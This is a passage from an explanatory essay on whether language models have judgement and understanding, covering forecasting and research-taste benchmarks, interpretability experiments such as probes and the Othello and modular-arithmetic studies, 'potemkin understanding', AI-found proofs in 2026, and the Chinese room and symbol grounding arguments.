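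So models don't entirely lack metacognition, but what they have is patchy and users can't safely rely on it. Having some doesn't make Epistemia any less likely, since a trainee can accept a well-calibrated answer with as little thought as a badly calibrated one.

### Forecasts and research proposals

Forecasting contests test whether a model can weigh evidence and be suitably unsure. Forecasters give probabilities and score worse when they are confidently wrong, however persuasive their reasons sound. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in that year's Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. No AI system had won it before. Metaculus also compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a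 statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

Models probably could not do this without some way to represent uncertainty. But forecasting leaves out part of judgement, because the people who write the questions have already decided what to ask, when the answer is due and what will count as an answer. Hannah's teacher is not given a question, so she has to notice for herself that she could hold off correcting the mistake.

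Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and was very confident about. Models had to say which proposal that researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

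Newer models didn't close the gap. In November, Sarah Wang reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance on TASTE and that two other recent models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest models available, so a model can evidently be good at hard problems without agreeing with researchers about which problems to work on.

With only 92 pairs, a model's score could easily be off by ten points. The human standard is also less reliable than 77% suggests. Before the discussions, and without selecting the confident judgements, researchers agreed only 53% of the time about proposals on the same question. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough information to judge them. No one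 has carried out all the proposals to see which would have worked.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from literature up to 2025, with the papers that researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models usually found the right tasks and general methods but rarely the specific approaches that people pursued. When experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. This suggests that the mismatch wasn't simply due to the models having good ideas that nobody else had thought of.

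Judgement doesn't simply follow from technical skill. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes TASTE-BENCH, a test in which models choose between two ways of continuing a long task. GPT-5.5 ranked eighth of 11 models on a standard programming test but second on TASTE-BENCH, while DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked fifth on the programming test and tenth on TASTE-BENCH. The two rankings were related across all 11 models, but there were too few models to say how closely.

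### Missing facts and poor weighing

If a chatbot advises Hannah's teacher to let the mistake continue, it may not have been told that Hannah cried last week, or it may have been told and given that fact too little weight. More information would help in the first case but might not help at all in the second.

McCarthy's answer, that judges know nothing we can't tell a computer, assumes that the computer lacks only facts. We can test this by having the teacher tell the model about the tears, the bell and the pupils who are copying. If it now suggests a quiet word at Hannah's desk and a correct example on the board, it lacked information. If it lists all the considerations but gives the same advice as before, it probably can't weigh them.

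A second check is to give a person the same written description. If an experienced teacher who has never met Hannah also says to let the mistake run, we shouldn't blame the model's judgement. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, makes a similar comparison. Its human experts get the same time limit, computing power and coding model as the AI systems. Before starting, they spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, so they are less likely to do badly for lack of background knowledge.

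Without such a comparison, a poor result can be hard to interpret. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. But employees know things about their colleagues, their readers and last year's projects that the models may not have been given, so a capable freelancer with the same instructions might also have failed.

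Researchers can also change a detail that shouldn't matter. Hannah's teacher should get the same advice whichever fact she mentions first. In *TASTE*, swapping the order of two proposals changed the probabilities models gave by up to 25 percentage points. No fact about the proposals had changed, so this must be a failure of weighing.

The same test has even clearer evidence of poor weighing. Some pairs of proposals answered the same research question, and the instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. The models focused on it anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, even though they had less information. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% on the full test when it had more time to reason, with no new information about the proposals. On pairs that answered different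 questions, it reached 69%, which is not far below the estimate for people.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) points to a similar problem. Twelve models judged whether research proposals were sound, and they accepted 74% of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models then accepted only 36.1% of the sound proposals. The harsher prompt mostly made them reject more proposals of both kinds. Llama-3.3-70B was a partial exception in a comparison with experts' judgements. The harsher prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it rejected from 5.4% to 55.6%, and it still accepted 74.4% of the sound ones. This suggests that the model had some ability to tell them apart that the ordinary prompt didn't elicit.

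Some facts are hard to supply to a model because nobody can put them into words. A teacher may see from Hannah's face that she is about to work it out, but be unable to say what in her expression shows it. A model with a camera might pick up some of this. If its advice then improved, that would be further evidence that it had been missing information.

A model that lacks a fact can also ask for it, but choosing what to ask takes judgement. It lacks hundreds of facts about Hannah, and only a few of them matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model fills in routine gaps for itself, asks when an answer could change the outcome and waits for the user on important decisions. This describes well what a sensible assistant would do, though it comes from the company selling the model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that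 the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user wanted.

When the history student decided to cut the paragraph on Italian painting, she knew that her tutor dislikes digressions, but she hadn't told the model. Her choice may therefore have depended on this fact rather than on judgement the model lacked. To find out, she could have told the model about her tutor's tastes and asked it which paragraph to cut.

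## Pattern recognition and understanding: what models have been shown to do

Pattern recognition means detecting regularities in data and using them on new cases. Understanding a subject means grasping how its facts or ideas relate, well enough to explain them and use them in new cases. The two overlap. When the young Timothy Gowers noticed that the differences between cube numbers follow a rule, he recognised a pattern and understood cubes better as a result. People who dismiss what a model does as "mere pattern recognition" must therefore mean something narrower by the term.

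Sceptics who say that a model only recognises patterns could mean several things. Suppose a model correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. It may be repeating an answer from its training data. It may have been trained on 36 + 58 and 36 + 60 and be interpolating, or estimating a value between the two answers, as someone might guess a ten-year-old's height from the heights of a nine-year-old and an eleven-year-old. Or it may be using a collection of tricks that usually work, without having learned the general principle of addition. Each claim needs different evidence, and different claims could be true of the same model on different questions.

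### Why models can't just be looking things up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that does nothing except look things up. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. The machine finds one that begins the way the current conversation has begun and types the next line. It could converse sensibly for an hour, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. Other philosophers later named it Blockhead.

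A language model can't work like this. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible messages 20 tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

Almost all of these are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, that would leave 10⁴⁴. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most about 10¹³ passages of that length. Some messages will have appeared in the training text, because many people ask the same things, but most longer ones will not have, so the model can't look them up.

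Models memorise some text word for word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers partly separated this from other abilities by removing the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The models became worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text they were given. So a model may be repeating memorised text in a particular answer, but repetition can't explain everything models do.

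Block argued that we can't tell whether something is intelligent from its behaviour alone, because it matters how the behaviour comes about. Linguists and psychologists make a related distinction between performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, and competence, the underlying ability. A tired accountant may get a sum wrong although she knows how to add, and a five-year-old may recite "seven eights are fifty-six" without knowing what multiplication is.

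Models can also perform below or above their competence. The ones that built poor towers because they measured each block only once could have done better. A model whose training data included the exam questions may score above its competence. Test scores are therefore easier to interpret if researchers also know how the model got its answers.

### How researchers look inside a model

In the verb experiment that Millière and Buckner report, a model did worse after researchers erased its information about singular and plural. Researchers have to find such information before they can erase it, and they often do so with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read one fact from a model's internal states.

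To train a probe for number, researchers run many sentences through the model and save the list of numbers that represents the subject of each sentence at a chosen layer. They label each list "singular" or "plural". The probe then learns a set of weights, **w**, and a constant, *b*, so that for a list **x** the score

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If it also works on sentences that it has not met before, the information is there.

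A real representation contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the model represents "keys" as (3, 1) and "key" as (−1, 3), and the probe learns the weights (2, −1) and a constant of zero. The probe classifies "keys" as plural because its score is positive (2 × 3 − 1 = 5), and "key" as singular because its score is negative (2 × (−1) − 3 = −5).

A probe can find information in a model's internal state that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the child's hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing the internal state and watching what happens to the output.

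In the example, researchers could remove the component along the probe's direction. Subtracting (2, −1) from "keys" leaves (1, 2), and adding (2, −1) to "key" also gives (1, 2). Both words now score zero, with nothing left to distinguish singular from plural. If the model then chooses the wrong verb more often, and erasing something unrelated does less harm, the model was using that information. We therefore learn more from the experiment that Millière and Buckner report than we would from a successful probe.

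### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use evidence from probes and interventions to argue that models have three kinds of understanding. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected.

**Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature, or direction in the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet, that was strongly activated by the Golden Gate Bridge's name, phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", mentions of it in other languages, and photographs of it. Other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated the feature only weakly.

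The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its beautiful orange colour, instead of answering that it was an AI without a body. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show whether the feature refers to the actual bridge, as a person's thought can.

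Researchers find such features with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which has known faults. It may split one concept into several features or pick up statistical accidents. The intervention suggests that this feature is not an accident, because an accident would be unlikely to make the model talk so consistently about one bridge.

**State-of-the-world understanding** means connecting concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and keeping track of facts that change. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the model trained on lists of Othello moves, whose internal states contain a record of the board. Othello is a good test because one move can flip many discs, so a player given only the list of moves has to work through the game to know which colour is on a square.

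Kenneth Li and colleagues excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and every game that followed it, from the model's training data. The model still made legal moves in those games, so it hadn't just memorised sequences. Li and colleagues then changed a disc from black to white in the model's internal record of the board, without changing the list of moves. The model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one, so it was evidently using the record to choose its moves.

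Later work found that the model's record of the board was simpler than it had first seemed. The model tracked which pieces were "mine" and "yours" rather than which were black and white, which makes sense for predicting the moves of two players who take turns. It relied on the record less near the end of a game, when few squares are empty and easier shortcuts may be enough.

**Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small transformer to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which goes once round the clock and lands on 13. They showed the model some of the possible sums, kept the rest for testing and didn't tell it the rule.

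The model soon got all of its training sums right and most of the test sums wrong, as one would expect if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers looked inside and found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle. The numbers 55 and 71 become 55/113 and 71/113 of a full turn, and the model combines them using the school formula

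$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

and the matching one for sines. Going past a full turn brings you back round the circle, so the model never has to subtract 113.

To choose an answer, the model gives each possible number *c* a score of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(55 + 71 - c)}{113}\right)$$

where *k* is how many times as fast the angle turns. The correct answer, 13, scores 1. With *k* = 1, however, 12 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. With *k* = 20 it would score only 0.44. Faster circles have the opposite weakness, because they also give high scores to some numbers far from 13. The model adds up the scores from five circles, and only the correct answer does well on all of them.

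Nanda and colleagues also switched off parts of the model at different points in its training. They found that the method based on angles developed while the model still relied on memory. The jump in accuracy came later, as the model discarded what it had memorised. This happened only when the training penalised large weights, which encourages simple solutions. The experiment therefore shows that a network can go from memorising cases to using the principle behind them, but not that it always will.

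### Many methods at once

Large models often use several methods for the same task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a mechanism that estimates the answer at about 92 with others that compute its last two digits (95) and its last digit (5), giving 95. No single part of the model carries out the addition the way children learn to do it on paper.

Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Some of the model's mechanisms contain general principles, while others are shortcuts, and a bad mechanism can override a good one. They mention models that have a mechanism for checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but whose answers also depend on whether the premises sound sensible. Such a model is more likely to accept "All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits"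 than an equally valid argument about apples, vegetations and institutions.

People rely on shortcuts too. Many accept a bad argument for a conclusion they believe, and most use tricks for mental arithmetic, such as adding 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, but think people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain as much as possible. They quote Einstein, who called this the grand aim of science. Scientists at their best, working together over centuries, do seem to look for such principles, but it is less obvious that the history student does. Still, a good tutor can push her towards one explanation that covers both wages and rents, while training puts no similar pressure on a large model to drop a shortcut that works.

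Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models understand some things, but that we shouldn't trust them as we would a person who gave the same answers, because we can't tell from a correct answer which mechanisms in the model produced it. In *Machine understanding*, a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues are also willing to credit language models with "some understanding of language".

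### Correct definitions and wrong examples

If models combine good mechanisms with bad ones, we should expect them to explain some things well and then get them wrong in practice. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that the word didn't fit the scheme.

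Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that an exam can test only a few of the possible questions on a subject, but works for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define a haiku incorrectly and write one incorrectly. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that a person can also use the concept. If models can be wrong in ways that no person would be, the same exam is much weaker evidence of what they understand.

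The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got 40% of the questions wrong that asked it to produce an example, and 40% of those that asked it to edit one. It also misjudged about 28% of the examples it was shown, where guessing would get half wrong. (The paper reports this last figure as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.)

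In another test, the models wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its original answer about 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini, so this sort of inconsistency varies a lot between models.

The weak point is the comparison with people, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't set the same tasks to a group of people. They say, with examples, that people who understood these concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Teachers know plenty of students who can recite a definition but not use it. The student who writes "the axis leans" in her exam and still thinks summer comes from being nearer the sun also has potemkin understanding. To address a related worry, the researchers tried requiring models to classify some examples correctly as well as give a definition. This only slightly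 improved predictions of how a model would do on further examples.

Some of the mistakes may also be failures of performance. A model receives tokens, not sounds, which probably makes rhymes harder, but this can't explain mistakes in game theory.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and today's would probably score differently. But a related study from July 2026, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, suggests that the general problem remains. It reports that models could tell when someone had used a technical term in the wrong context but were unreliable judges of definitions, sometimes missing that one was incomplete or rejecting a correct one. In the earlier study, by contrast, models were good with definitions but bad at using them. Both results fit the idea that a model can have several partly separate abilities with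 the same concept.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained why. The sun attracts each planet with a force that depends on their masses and on the distance *r* between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Newton's law gives us Kepler's ellipses, but it also applies to tides and falling apples.

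Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the force on a planet. Learning to predict this force should have been easy if the model already represented what determines it.

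The model predicted the forces badly. When the researchers looked for the formula that best fitted its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out the distance from the sun. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the law could be found from the examples.

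They also trained a transformer on Othello, and its top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But when they then trained it on small new tasks about the board, it often gave different answers for two games that had reached the same position. It was no more consistent than a network that had never been trained on Othello. It was also more likely to treat two different positions alike if both allowed the same next moves.

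This need not conflict with the finding that an Othello model keeps a record of the board, because the experiments test different things. Li and colleagues showed that their model used its record to choose moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model would still use the board when the task changed. One of their results is more favourable to the model. After further training to say which player had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. What it had learned about the game helped with another task, even if it wasn't a complete picture of the board.

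These specialized models had not been trained on physics books. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which presumably had been. They told the models that a planet was orbiting the sun and listed 450 of its positions. For ten of these they also gave the force, without identifying it as a force, and asked the models to fill in the other 440 numbers.

This is easy for anyone who suspects gravity. In the prompt that the researchers published, the number is 0.0000291 when the planet is 27.0 units from the sun. At the last position in the list, the planet is 25.6 units away, so the number should be

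$$0.0000291 \times \left(\frac{27.0}{25.6}\right)^2 \approx 0.0000323$$

Most of the models' answers were poor. The models would surely have stated Newton's law correctly if asked, so they seem to have missed that it applied. Students often make the same mistake in physics exams, and their teachers reasonably take it as a sign that they haven't fully understood the law.

Training on prediction may not have caused the orbit model's failure. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of it to how the data had been prepared. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and given each step its own token. The tokens therefore gave the model no initial information about which positions were close together. Because it never fully learned this, it couldn't work out distances, let alone forces.

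Liu and colleagues gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that the models learned to cope with small errors. What the models learned depended on how much of the past they could use. When a model could use the last 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal states almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it could use only the last two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly. This makes sense because Newton's law predicts a planet's next position from only its current position and motion, while an ellipse is easier to fit with more points.

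The researchers used probes here, which showed that the force was present in the models but not that the models used it. They also call the models that fitted ellipses "curve-fitters" and the others "physicists". The first label slightly undervalues fitting ellipses, since Kepler's ellipses brought a huge number of observations under one rule. The models that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately over long periods.

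### The proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI solved famous problems in mathematics, though none of these experiments would lead one to expect that this would happen soon. One of the most surprising results concerned a kind of puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose you are choosing dinner guests and must satisfy a list of conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carl". Each condition mentions three people. With *n* possible guests there are 2ⁿ guest lists, or about 10³⁰ for 100 people.

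Researchers had found better methods than trying every list, but the time these methods needed still grew exponentially with *n*. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method would need time of at least 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*. Computer scientists had relied on this assumption to show that many other problems were hard. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic then published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that a Claude model had found the central method without human input.

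The title means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. For example, if it grew like the square root of *n*, 100 guests would need about 2¹⁰ steps, or roughly a thousand, though this is not the new method's running time. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI released a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

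Repetition can't account for this result, because the text that models learn from mostly presented the hypothesis as true or at least very plausible. A model that repeated that text would have got the answer wrong.

A second result, from November, shows something different. A square table of numbers has a determinant and a permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, these are

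$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc$$

Both formulas quickly become enormous for larger tables. A 20-by-20 table gives more than two billion billion products to add up. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that first-year university students learn. Since the late 1970s, mathematicians had suspected that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that none exists, at least for methods built from additions and multiplications.

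To refute the hypothesis about dinner guests, AI had to find one method that works, but here it had to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. Testing more tables or filling in the gaps between familiar ones could never do this, because the proof needs an argument that covers every case.

Perhaps the models interpolated between known techniques rather than known answers, but mathematicians also usually build new proofs out of older ideas. Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years on another long-open problem called the Unique Games Conjecture, said that OpenAI's AI proof of it contains a completely new construction. If interpolation includes inventing new constructions, it is no longer a limitation that sets models apart from people. The proofs refute the narrower claim that models can handle only cases close to their training examples.

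These results also count against the claim that models lack the principles behind the cases they have met, but less decisively. A method that is only usually right is unlikely to produce a long proof without errors. If each of 1,000 steps had an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole proof was correct would be about 1 in 23,000. However, a model that can run a proof checker can find its mistakes and try again, so a finished proof doesn't show that the model firmly understood every step at the start. Developers can also choose which successes to publish. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and released solutions or progress on 372 of them, which is a large number of open problems but less than a tenth of the total.

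Beckmann and Queloz distinguish the principles that a model absorbs in training from the ability to find a new principle when it meets a new kind of problem. In 2025 they thought that models were weak at finding new principles. That view is now hard to defend for mathematics, where a model can work for a long time and use a checker to find out whether it has succeeded. Models' proofs are much weaker evidence of what they can do in subjects without such a check, and a model that can prove a great theorem may still fail to make a poem rhyme.

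So it is false that models always lack the underlying principle, though a particular model may well lack it on a particular topic. A user who can't look inside the model can test for this by changing the case, as a tutor might with the history student. If the model has explained why wages rose after the plague, the user can ask what would have happened if the plague had killed cattle instead of people.

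## The argument that models handle symbols without grasping their meaning

A sceptic could deny that a model knows what a cow is even if it answers the question about the cattle perfectly. On this view, the model only handles symbols, and their meaning comes from the people who write and read them.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He was responding to claims about a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had built to answer questions about simple stories. In one such story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a reader can infer that he didn't, and a program like Schank's could give the same answer. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories.

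Searle imagines being locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are "meaningless squiggles" to him. People outside pass in more characters, and he uses the rules to choose which ones to hand back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people are asking questions about stories, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, even though he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

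With the steps that Searle defends against his critics, the argument goes:

1. By following the rules, the man in the room does everything a computer does when it runs the program.
2. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
3. If the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does either.
4. Connecting the room to the outside world through cameras and motors wouldn't change this.
5. So no computer understands Chinese just because it runs the right program.

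Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does. But he thinks that understanding depends on the brain's biology, or on something with the same causal powers, and that a program has neither. He later summed up his view by saying that syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their form, isn't enough for semantics, or meaning.

According to the systems reply, step 3 is wrong because the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the piles of characters and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, but still wouldn't know the Chinese word for a hamburger.

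This answer assumes that a person understands whatever the processes inside him understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Jack Copeland objects that parts of our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole points out that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply won't give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. If the program has created someone who understands Chinese, that person need not be Searle, so his failure to understand it is weak evidence that nobody does.

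Searle could fairly reply that nobody has shown this second mind exists, but he is relying on an intuition about a system that is very hard to imagine. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has more than 100 billion weights and uses nearly all of them to produce each token. If the man did one multiplication a second, he would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. Such a slow system might still have a mind, and we have little reason to trust our first impression of it. The Chinese room is therefore a good argument that right answers don't prove understanding, but not that understanding is absent.

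Asking a model whether it understands language doesn't settle the question. In 2024, ChatGPT said that it understood English words, then agreed minutes later that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension.

Supporters of the robot reply reject step 4. They accept that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but say a computer in a robot's body could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from a camera, and some he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) sums up his answer as "just more Chinese".

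Jerry Fodor replied that even if a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between the robot and the world, another kind might work. Searle is right, though, that defenders of the robot reply give up the claim that handling symbols is enough by itself. They have to explain what kind of connection with the world would give the symbols meaning.

### The dictionary that explains words with other words

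In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own, rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) reports that he compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

The same thing can happen in English. Suppose a dictionary contains these entries:

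- **horse:** a large animal with hooves and a mane
- **hoof:** the hard foot of a horse
- **mane:** the long hair on a horse's neck

A reader who knows none of the three words and looks up "horse" will go from "horse" to "hoof" and back. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) concludes that at least some words must get their meaning from something other than definitions, almost certainly from our ability to pick out things in the world by sensing and acting.

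It also asks how many words we need to learn like this before we can learn the rest from definitions. We don't need to learn every word this way. If somebody shows the reader a horse, she can work out the other two words by looking at its feet and neck. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and reads that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one.

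Harnad thought the problem could be solved by connecting symbols to internal copies of how things look or sound, and to detectors for the features that things of one kind share. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish Harnad's question of how symbols can have meaning from Searle's question of what it takes to understand.

Harnad had in mind programs that follow written rules. A language model instead represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. For instance, the vector for "horse" ends up near the one for "pony". But this closeness doesn't obviously connect either vector with any animal. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

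### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this argument with a thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, finds the cable and listens in. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually can predict how B will reply to A. One day O feels lonely, so it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

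At first A notices nothing, because O has heard plenty of small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how well it works. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" stands for, so it can't build the catapult. It can still reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say similar things, and A may be satisfied. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. O can't help, so A will discover the deception if A survives the attack.

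The argument behind the story goes roughly like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of language, such as sounds or letters, and something outside language, especially what a speaker wants to communicate.
2. Form alone doesn't fix this relation.
3. A model trained only on text receives only form.
4. So such a model can't learn meaning.

The story supports step 2. O knows everything about which messages follow which, but that doesn't tell it what a coconut is.

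The story works less well as a prediction about models. Bender and Koller tried the cry for help on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies. Models in 2026 can give sensible advice about bears because they learned from a huge amount of writing about animals, weapons and emergencies, while O overheard only two people. But better advice doesn't refute step 2. An octopus that always gave the right advice would be like the man in the Chinese room, and we would still have to ask whether its words meant anything to it.

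### Meaning from relations between words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) reject step 1. They argue that words can get meaning from their conceptual role, which is how they relate to other words and ideas. We can't point at justice, for example, so we learn the word partly by learning that a punishment should fit the crime, that judges shouldn't take bribes and that people who suffer an injustice have a reason to complain. A model can learn these connections from text. If they make up the meaning of "justice", a model that has learned them has learned at least some of what the word means.

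One difficulty is knowing which connections count. "Justice" is connected with "law", "law" with "parliament" and "parliament" with "London". If a word's meaning depends on all its connections, a view known as holism, learning any new fact changes what some words mean. If the history student learned that rents fell after the plague, the meaning of "rent" would change for her. She and her tutor could hardly disagree about rents, because they would mean different things by the word.

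A defender can reply that two people's meanings need only be similar, or that only some connections count. The meaning of "rent" seems to include that a tenant pays it, but not that it fell in the fourteenth century. This is sensible, though philosophers haven't agreed on how to tell which connections count.

Connections between words also don't determine what would make a sentence true. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have connected "water" with rain, thirst and washing in the same ways. But if someone pointed to a glass of H₂O and said "This is water", the sentence would be true in our language and false in theirs. Something besides a word's connections to other words must therefore determine what it refers to.

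This is a bigger problem for "water" and "horse" than for "justice". Piantadosi and Hill could accept that conceptual role provides only part of the meaning of words like "water", but then a model needs some connection to the world to get the rest.

### How training could connect a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training can provide this connection. They distinguish five senses of "grounding". A representation may be connected to sensing and movement, to other words, to what speakers understand in common, to a store of knowledge, or to the thing it stands for. They argue that only the last, referential grounding, can make a model's state be about horses. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that this is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

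Their solution draws on function-based theories of content, which explain what a state is about by what it is for. For example, a heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but it is for pumping, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive. A frog has nerve cells that respond to small, dark, moving things and make it shoot out its tongue. Frogs kept these cells because the cells helped them catch food. On one version of the theory, the cells' signal is therefore about food, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. We couldn't explain the mistake if the signal were about whatever sets it off, since pellets set it off too.

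In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière set out two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

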